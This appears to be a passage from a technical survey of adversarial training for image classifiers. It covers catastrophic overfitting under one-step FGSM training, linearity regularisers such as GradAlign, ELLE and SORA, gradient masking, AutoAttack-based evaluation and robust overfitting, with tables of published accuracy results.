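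Other measures show the same pattern. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured the error of the linear prediction at the FGSM point. This error jumped when FGSM training collapsed, but stayed negligible throughout a run with TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined the decision boundary after the collapse. A perturbation 20% as long as the full FGSM step, or 1.6/255, lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy rose again as the perturbation grew longer. A new region of the correct class had formed around the point where FGSM lands, with a band of misclassified points between it and the natural image. The natural images also ended up much closer to the boundary.

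The FGSM direction itself failed before this region formed. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli restarted a run just before its collapse and tested it batch by batch. Between batches 140 and 392, at 196 batches per epoch, PGD accuracy fell to zero and FGSM perturbations of every length became ineffective. The input gradient grew quickly and the short perturbations became the most damaging only after that.

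In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed the same oscillation over a wider range. A collapsed network did well on FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but badly at 2/255. When they reversed the direction, the results swapped. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that training with a fixed step size lowers the loss only in the narrow regions where the perturbations land.

### A single filter

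Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM perturbations of size 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

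The filter breaks linearity by switching ReLUs on and off. On a natural image its output is negative at most positions, so most of its ReLUs are off. A little random noise turns almost half of them on. If a network had only this filter, with equal output weights at every position, the cosine between the two gradients would be

n₁₂ / √(n₁n₂),

where n₁ is the number of active positions in the natural image, n₂ the number in the noisy image, and n₁₂ the number active in both. With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 500 and n₁₂ = 10, for example, the cosine is 0.1. A perturbation too small to see has replaced nearly all the terms that make up the gradient.

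Gradient alignment is high at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a very wide one-layer network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and usually close to 1 for small perturbation budgets. A ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM is therefore a good approximation early in training, and the weights have to change a lot before it fails.

Zeroing the filter showed what destroyed linearity in this small network. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because gradients can line up again without the boundary moving away from the images. The researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

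### GradAlign

If lost linearity causes the collapse, preserving linearity should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with GradAlign, which adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to ordinary FGSM training:

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))).

Here η is a random perturbation within the box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike CURE's penalty, this one does not shrink just because the loss becomes less steep. The researchers also combined FGSM training with a version of CURE's penalty and with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

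| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, gradient-length penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM, CURE penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM, GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse. At 16/255, the results with the gradient-length penalty varied widely between runs, while both penalties on changes in the gradient worked reliably. This is better evidence for linearity than most of the CURE and LLR experiments provide, since the penalty that doesn't depend on steepness gave the best result. It doesn't completely separate the effect of linearity from that of steepness, because the FGSM loss in the objective still rewards a less steep network.

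GradAlign prevented the collapse over 200 epochs at 8/255, and even at a budget of 32/255. At 32/255 the network classified only 23% of natural images correctly, so that result tests the mechanism but does not provide a useful classifier. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 44.5%, compared with 42.8% for random starts. At 16/255 its accuracy was 28.9% under PGD but 20.6% under AutoAttack, so the PGD test was too weak at that budget.

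GradAlign brings almost no benefit where FGSM training does not collapse. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, FGSM training reached 30.6% robust accuracy without GradAlign and 30.5% with it. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8% at 8/255. At 16/255, where two-step PGD often collapses, it raised the average from 9.9% to 29.8%.

GradAlign makes training about three times slower than FGSM alone, which removes much of the reason for using a one-step attack. Its penalty contains input gradients, so computing the weight update requires differentiating through a gradient computation (double backpropagation). In Li and Yu's measurements, an epoch took 3.3 minutes with GradAlign and 1.3 minutes with FGSM.

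### Cheaper ways to keep the attack working

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid double backpropagation by comparing losses instead of gradients. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points a and b in the box around an image, and a third point c on the line between them:

c = (1 − t)a + tb,

with t random between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at c is the matching weighted average of its values at a and b. ELLE penalises the squared difference,

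[ L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b) ]².

For a quadratic loss, the expression in brackets equals −½t(1 − t)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a), so the penalty measures curvature without computing second derivatives. In the two-pixel example with k = 30, the natural image is the midpoint between the corners (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). The losses at these corners are 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7, but the loss at the midpoint is 1.0. The difference of 0.3 shows that the loss is not linear between the corners.

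The test needs only three extra loss values and ordinary backpropagation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it prevented the collapse even with large budgets and long training schedules. Independent results are less favourable. ELLE did much worse than GradAlign in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE stayed robust on some difficult datasets where most one-step methods failed, but it used substantially more computation or memory than the fastest methods.

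SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, does not penalise curvature at all. It changes the size of the training step when the loss starts to bend. It relies on two gradients that one-step training already computes: g at the starting point, and g′ at the perturbed input, which backpropagation supplies almost for free during the weight update. Let p = sign(g). The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after a step of size α. Write r for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero, at the highest loss along that line, after a distance of

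α / (1 − r).

SORA uses this formula with a fixed numerator of 0.02 and a maximum step of 2ε, which is about 0.063 for a budget of 8/255. When the slope hardly changes (r = 0.9), the formula gives 0.2, so SORA uses the maximum instead. With r = 0.5 the step is 0.04, and with r = 0 it is 0.02, or about 5/255. SORA averages r over recent batches and uses the average to calculate the step for the next batch. For each colour value, it then draws a random step between zero and the calculated one, so that the perturbations do not always land in the same place.

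On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training, a sign that the loss stayed nearly linear. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, it kept adjusting the step. It reached 35.5% accuracy there under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, while N-FGSM and AAER, two other fast methods, reached 1.9% each. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with SORA at 18.6%, AAER at 17.2% and N-FGSM at 15.5%. N-FGSM and AAER used the best settings from earlier work instead of settings tuned for the new dataset, which probably hurt them on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets.

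Removing the step-size rule cut SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random draw for each colour value had almost no effect (45.4%), so this result gives little support to the idea that varied perturbations prevent the collapse.

### Planting the cause in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked in the training images for the reason the loss stops being locally linear. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own smooth pattern of +1s and −1s, multiplied it by a strength β and added it to every image of that class. A network can identify the class from the pattern alone, but an attacker with a budget close to β can almost erase the pattern.

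At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images does not collapse. With the added patterns, robust accuracy fell to zero when their strength, β, was similar to the budget. When β was far below the budget, the network did not use the patterns and training went normally. When β was far above it, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found the same effect on other datasets, including SVHN and ImageNet-100, with a larger network, and with ℓ2 budgets.

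For β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, they tested what the network relied on by showing it images without patterns and images with the pattern of another class. With ordinary training, the network used only the patterns. With PGD training, it combined them with the original content of the images. With FGSM training, it did the same until about epoch 8, when training collapsed and the network went back to using the patterns alone.

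The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it shot up and ended about 100 times higher. According to the researchers, curvature rises because a network has to become more nonlinear to combine easy features with harder, more robust ones. PGD remains effective despite this extra curvature, but FGSM fails, and the training loss then no longer rewards the harder features.

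To test the explanation, they removed from each image everything that mathematically overlapped with the patterns, so that the two kinds of feature no longer interacted. Training then did not collapse at any of the strengths or budgets they had tried, and curvature stayed low under both attacks. This is the strongest part of their case because they changed the data and predicted the effect on both curvature and robustness.

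The link to unaltered images is less certain. Curvature goes through the same two stages on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and removing fine detail from the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, the same filtering left it at 0.0%. If features in natural images cause the collapse, fine detail is only part of the cause.

Strong patterns can even make the loss so nonlinear that PGD fails. On ImageNet-100, PGD failed to find adversarial examples for some collapsed networks, but AutoAttack found them. A low PGD success rate after one-step training therefore does not prove that a network escaped the collapse.

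### Cause and direction

The order of events in FGSM training supports the view that losing local linearity causes the loss of robustness. Teymourian and colleagues tracked a run in which gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Fifty batches is a short lead in a single run, but this result and GradAlign's success in preventing the collapse together make it unlikely that the loss of linearity is merely a consequence of lost robustness.

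Local linearity affects robustness here through the training attack. FGSM needs a nearly linear loss to find harmful perturbations, and a network that no longer trains on harmful perturbations loses its robustness to them. This explains why GradAlign adds nothing where FGSM already works, and why SORA can prevent the collapse by changing step sizes instead of penalising curvature. These experiments therefore do not show that linearity protects a finished network, and even an untrained ResNet-18, which cannot yet classify images, has a gradient alignment of 0.85.

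An attack can also become ineffective without the bending that FGSM produces. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on one-step DeepFool, which adjusts the length of the perturbation for each image. Robust accuracy began to fall at about epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The training perturbations had become too short. Longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones, and no new region of the correct class appeared along the attack direction.

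Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a small five-layer network with FGSM at 16/255 and saw robustness recover after a collapse even though local linearity stayed near zero. They concluded that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. This is a counterexample from one simple architecture at a large perturbation budget, so it does not show how larger networks usually behave. The result is plausible because gradient alignment averages over random points, and FGSM can still find a harmful perturbation if the loss bends mostly in directions that do not affect the attack.

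The attack also affects how linear the loss is. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments, the same data pushed curvature up under both attacks, but only PGD limited the increase. Training with an effective attack penalises the curvature that hides high losses, which keeps the loss close enough to linear for the attack to continue working. With FGSM, a small increase in curvature can weaken the attack, so training stops penalising curvature and the loss becomes more curved still. This feedback loop would explain why the collapse is so fast and why most collapsed networks don't recover on their own.

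## Attacks of increasing strength against flattened models

The near-linearity that keeps a one-step attack effective during training also helps anyone who attacks the finished network. If the local linearity error γ is small, FGSM comes close to the highest loss possible within the perturbation budget, so further steps can add little.

### How close one step comes to the best attack

By the definition of γ, the true loss never differs from its linear prediction, L(x) + g·δ, by more than γ. The FGSM perturbation is the one that makes this prediction as large as possible. Call the largest predicted loss P:

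P = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

At the FGSM point, the true loss is at least P − γ. Everywhere else in the box, the prediction is at most P, so the true loss is at most P + γ. The best possible attack can therefore exceed FGSM by no more than

(P + γ) − (P − γ) = 2γ.

Suppose the loss at the natural image is 0.3, the rise predicted from the gradient is 0.9, and γ is 0.1. Then P is 1.2, so FGSM reaches a loss of at least 1.1 and no attack exceeds 1.3, however many steps it takes and whether or not it uses gradients. In the two-pixel example with γ = 0.3, FGSM reaches 1.0 and the best attack reaches 1.4, so the gap is 0.4, within the bound of 0.6.

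The bound limits only what an attacker can gain after the first step. In the numerical example, FGSM has already cut the probability of the correct class from 74% to at most 33%, and it would cut it further on a steeper linear loss. Flatness leaves the gradient available to an attacker and makes it a more accurate guide to how the loss changes across the whole perturbation budget.

With two classes, the bound on the loss also bounds accuracy. An image is misclassified once its loss passes ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so P must be within γ of 0.69 for FGSM to fail on an image where a better attack would succeed. For γ = 0.1, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under the best attack differ by at most the share of images with P between 0.59 and 0.79. With ten classes, the loss bound constrains accuracy less tightly. An image with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 may be classified correctly or incorrectly, so two attacks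 can reach almost the same loss but cause different numbers of misclassifications.

### One step against many

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much advantage stronger attacks have over weaker ones on a flattened network. Using an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, they attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning it on DeepFool examples.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
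|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7-step PGD | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Replacing FGSM with 20-step PGD lowers accuracy by 37.8 percentage points on the ordinary network but by only 4.1 points on the fine-tuned one. FGSM produces about 62% as many errors as PGD on the ordinary network and 90% as many on the fine-tuned one. The researchers remark that robust models are in this sense "easier to fool", since a simple attack works almost as well as a complex one. They are referring to the effort an attacker needs, as PGD causes errors on far fewer images for the fine-tuned network (43.1%) than for the ordinary one (99.8%).

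They attribute the small gap to the lower curvature of the loss, which agrees with the 2γ bound. However, their budget is half the usual 8, and for a smooth loss the error of a linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the distance. At the full budget, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD loses 10.3 points between FGSM and 20-step PGD. Their MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, keeps 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 91.8% under one run of 100-step PGD and 89.3% with 20 restarts. The 6.3-point drop from FGSM to the strongest attack more than doubles the error rate, so this network is not close to linear across its training budget, even though it is robust at that budget.

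### Gradient masking

Weak and strong attacks can also give similar results because both fail. If the gradient is useless, taking more gradient steps may not help, so a small gap between FGSM and PGD does not by itself show that the loss is flat or the network is robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns from masking caused by a defence's design. FGSM training can produce the learned kind, as in catastrophic overfitting. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the designed kind obfuscated gradients and divide it into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains steps without a usable derivative or causes numerical errors. Stochastic gradients vary between computations because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence applies so many successive computations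 to an input that the derivative becomes extremely small or large.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found obfuscated gradients in seven. Attacks adapted to each of the seven defeated six completely and one partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was meant to make networks less linear. Its designers accepted Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that near-linearity makes networks fragile, so they replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding appeared to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. PGD adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%.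 The encoding may not have caused the whole shortfall, because the encoded network had trained against a weaker attack. But most of its apparent advantage came from the difficulty of computing a useful gradient.

Masking can also distort measurements of flatness, because researchers estimate γ with a gradient search. If a network's scores are multiplied by a million, for example, the search has no gradient to follow and may estimate γ as zero. The true γ is enormous if the budget contains an adversarial example. A low estimate of γ is therefore convincing only if attacks that don't rely on the same gradient also fail.

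### Tests for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not fool every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

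None of these five signs should appear if the gradient attack searches well, so each suggests that the search has failed. But a network can mask its gradients and show none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the habit of treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise.

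*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes a sixth sign, a large accuracy gap between a one-step attack and stronger attacks. The networks it flagged include some trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. The sign detects gradients that are misleading at the image itself, and such gradients are common. The ordinary network in the table above has a gap of 37.8 points, yet PGD still fools it easily. A large gap is therefore a reason to distrust the FGSM result, but not necessarily the PGD result.

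The remedy depends on why an attack fails. More steps help if the search stopped too early, and restarts help if it ended at a poor local maximum. A different loss function helps if the cross-entropy has become too flat to give a usable gradient. If the gradient carries no information, only a gradient-free search or a substitute gradient will help. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images before classifying them, tests for this last case. The researchers replaced one defence's gradient with random noise, found that the attack worked about as well as before, and concluded that the defence's apparent robustness came from masking.

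### AutoAttack

Researchers who choose their own attack settings can, even unintentionally, choose weak ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed this problem with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
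- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, using a linear approximation of that boundary. It also tries nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** searches at random and sees only the network's scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The loss in the second attack is a form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores before the softmax. Let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the highest and third-highest scores, z_y the score of the correct class, and z_r the highest score among the wrong classes. The basic version is

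DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.14. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves the DLR at −0.5 but cuts the cross-entropy to about 0.000000002. Overconfidence alone therefore does not weaken an attack that uses the DLR. The targeted version replaces z_r with the score of the target class and slightly changes the denominator.

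Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks with no random component. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and the reduction exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The table shows six of their CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The first three networks come from PGD training, CURE and LLR. The last three use defences published in 2019 and 2020 by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al.

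| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| CURE | 41.7% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 41.4% |
| LLR | 55.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
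| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

For the first three networks, the three gradient attacks agree to within about three points, and Square Attack, a random search, is at least seven points weaker than the best of them, as one would expect if the gradients are useful. For the last three, the attacks disagree by 39 to 89 points. In Atzmon's network, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work. On Xiao's network, Square Attack did better than every gradient attack.

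These results strengthen the evidence from the curvature penalties. CURE and LLR remain robust under attacks that use other losses or no gradients, so masking is unlikely to explain their robustness. LLR is the one network whose reported accuracy AutoAttack could not lower. Its linearity may have helped, but Qin and colleagues had already tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which left few further errors for AutoAttack to find.

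### Nonlinearity that training leaves behind

Qin and colleagues compared the accuracy of networks trained with LLR and with adversarial training under increasingly strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell 5.64 points, from 54.43% under their weakest attack to 48.79% under their strongest. The LLR network's fell 2.18 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%. Judged by the weakest attack alone, adversarial training would have wrongly appeared more robust than LLR. The researchers suggest that some gradient obfuscation may occur even under standard adversarial training.

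The larger drop may also come from the strongest attack's different aim, and not only from curvature in the network's scores. The weaker attacks target whichever wrong class has the highest score at the time, while the strongest tries every class in turn. Suppose that all scores are exactly linear, and that the correct class leads class A by 1 and class B by 2. Within the budget, an attacker can reduce the first lead by 0.8 or the second by 2.5. An attack that targets A may leave a lead of 0.2, while an attack that targets B succeeds. In a separate set of results from the same paper, the drop from targeting every class was 5.2 points for adversarial training, 1.9 for LLR and only 1.0 for TRADES, although TRADES does not specifically penalise nonlinearity. The size of the drop is therefore an imperfect measure of how curved a loss is.

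An attack can also use near-linearity to choose its target class. On ImageNet, AutoAttack tries only nine of the 999 wrong classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) takes the 100 highest-scoring candidates, divides each class's score gap by the size of that gap's gradient, and ranks them by the result, smallest first. In the example, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for A and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for B, so B comes first even though its score is lower. MALT then runs targeted APGD on the first nine.

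On nine robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and lowered robust accuracy by up to a further 0.07 points. It needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. MALT had few extra successes, but the reduction in computation is good evidence that gradients at the natural image remain informative as far as the adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues also measured the gradient directly and found that it changed very little along random directions but noticeably more along adversarial ones. They did not compare robust networks with ordinary ones, so their measurements do not show that adversarial training caused the near-linearity.

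The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows clearer signs of masking. Under the norm and perturbation budget used in training, both versions of APGD reduced its accuracy to 90.6%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it further, to 88.6%. The gap is much larger under the ℓ2 norm, where a decision-only attack exposed a weakness that PGD did not. Even under that attack, the network was more robust than an ordinarily trained one.

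The network's threshold filters, whose gradient is zero below the threshold, could explain why the problem is worse under the ℓ2 norm. The training budget lets each pixel change by at most 0.3. An ℓ2 budget of 4.5 lets an attacker change 56 pixels by 0.6 each, which could push them past thresholds they could not reach during training. If so, the flat region below the threshold protects the network against changes within its training budget but also hides its weakness to larger ones.

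Even multi-step training can produce gradient masking under the norm it was designed for. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. Two of the runs ended as follows.

| Run | Natural images | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
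| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Choosing between these networks by PGD accuracy would have meant picking the one with half the robustness. The unstable network had a rugged loss surface, and the gradients at successive attack steps pointed in conflicting directions. At these settings, seven of ten runs showed masking, which the researchers defined as PGD accuracy at least eight points above Square Attack accuracy. No runs showed masking when the weight on the TRADES robustness term was raised from 3 to 6, and all ten did when it was lowered to 1. Some runs recovered without intervention.

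As in catastrophic overfitting, performance against the training attack suddenly improved when masking began, and the perturbed training images sometimes became easier to classify than the natural ones.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the standard test on RobustBench (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), but the full attack is often unnecessary for robust networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened version without FAB on a quarter of the test images and reports accuracies only about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. The paper explains that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps, while extra steps on the remaining images rarely succeed. The 2γ bound predicts this pattern for networks with a nearly linear loss, though it would also occur if the extra steps were ineffective.

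The software that runs an attack can matter more than the number of steps. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), describes AttackBench, a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. They plot a network's accuracy against the perturbation budget for each attack, then measure how close the curve comes to the best result any attack achieved. A score of 100% means no other attack did better at any budget. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Robust accuracy measured with the weaker version could be far too high even if the network's gradients are perfectly informative.

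Masking also appears where nobody intended a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a mark on a ballot. After ordinary training, some were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 0 and 1, and the input gradient became zero. The researchers overcame the problem with a modified DLR loss. (The original needs a third-highest score, and these networks have only two classes.)

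In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether an attack's path indicates robustness. The study trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST twice, with PGD budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded the cosine between gradients at successive attack steps. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Under an attack with a budget of 0.2, however, the first network had 8.4% accuracy and the second had 68.2%. Durgule concludes that the smoothness of an attack's path does not measure robustness.

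The conclusion is sound in principle, because a loss can be both linear and steep, but the comparison exaggerates the mismatch. The cosines come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%. The 60-point difference appears only at a budget of 0.2, which is farther than those attack paths went.

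## Robustness outside the original training conditions

Durgule's attack used twice the budget used in training. Any test differs from training at least in its images, which are new, and adversarially trained models generalise to new images much worse than ordinarily trained models do.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy over 200 epochs. Test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped. It then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on adversarial training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

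| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline on CIFAR-10 is much milder at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets.

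The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point for a ResNet-18. The network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, 0.2 points below the best checkpoint of the run. Early stopping also explains much of the apparent progress after 2017. TRADES had beaten Mądry and colleagues' network by almost ten points, but its reported 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture against the same attack.

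Other remedies did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. With penalties on large weights, the ResNet-18 had at most 47.0% robust accuracy. Cutout and mixup, two common ways of altering the training images, gave 51.2% and 50.9%. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 more photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. Later work found that penalising sharpness with respect to the weights also helps. On RobustBench, a method of this kind has 56.2% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for TRADES on the same architecture.

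### Linearity around new images

The flatness produced by adversarial training extends to images outside the training set. Most of the curvature measurements in trained networks used test images, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* adds a much larger sample by measuring ELLE's squared linearity error on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For a typical image, this error was about 190 times smaller after PGD training than after ordinary training, so the loss deviated from a straight line by roughly a fourteenth as much.

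It is an open question whether this linearity deteriorates during robust overfitting. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that the loss on natural test images keeps falling while the loss on attacked ones rises. By Qin and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, the difference between these two losses cannot exceed |g·δ| + γ. As the difference grows, the loss around test images must therefore become steeper, more curved or both, unless this bound was very loose at first. Comparing FGSM with PGD at the best and final checkpoints would help to distinguish steepness from curvature, because PGD would have no advantage over FGSM if the loss were steeper but still linear.

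*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) proposes that robustness slowly declines after a drop in the learning rate because the smaller updates let training move into regions where the loss curves more and more sharply with respect to the weights. This is only weak evidence about linearity in the input. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked input curvature during PGD training, but to study catastrophic overfitting rather than this slow decline.

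The experiments with activation functions come closest to a test. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with activations of different curvature, and found that networks with more sharply curved activations had larger input-Hessian eigenvalues on test images.

| Activation, from most to least curved | Robust, training images | Robust, test, best checkpoint | Robust, test, end |
|---|---|---|---|
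| LiSHT | 92.3% | 50.3% | 47.2% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 49.4% | 48.9% |

With SiLU, the flattest activation, robust accuracy fell by only 0.5 points after its peak, compared with 3.1 for LiSHT. But most of the change came from a worse fit to the training images, and the peak was no higher. An ordinary ReLU network had higher robust accuracy than SiLU both at its best checkpoint (51.1%) and at the end of training (49.3%). On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished ahead of ReLU, with 24.3% against 18.8%, but early stopping removed the difference. Lower input curvature was therefore associated with less overfitting, but it did not make the network more robust than early stopping could.

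### Larger budgets and other norms

Protection weakens quickly once an attacker's perturbations exceed the maximum size used in training. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted attacks on most images at that size, but on almost none at four times that size. Most of the nearest boundary points therefore lay beyond the training limit. The boundary was still flatter at such points than in an ordinary network, which suggests that the flatness extends beyond the distance at which most images are protected.

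Models can also be less robust when the attack uses a different norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several norms. Average robustness across the norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and worst-case robustness was 23.5 points lower. Models trained with ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values.

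A linear loss can behave in the same way. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With an ℓ1 budget of ε, the increase is ε times the largest absolute entry, provided the valid pixel range leaves enough room. The table compares two gradients that allow the same increase under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are illustrative.

| Gradient | Rise in loss, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 |
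|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 entries of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 96 entries of size 0.32, the rest zero | 0.96 | 1.57 | 3.84 |

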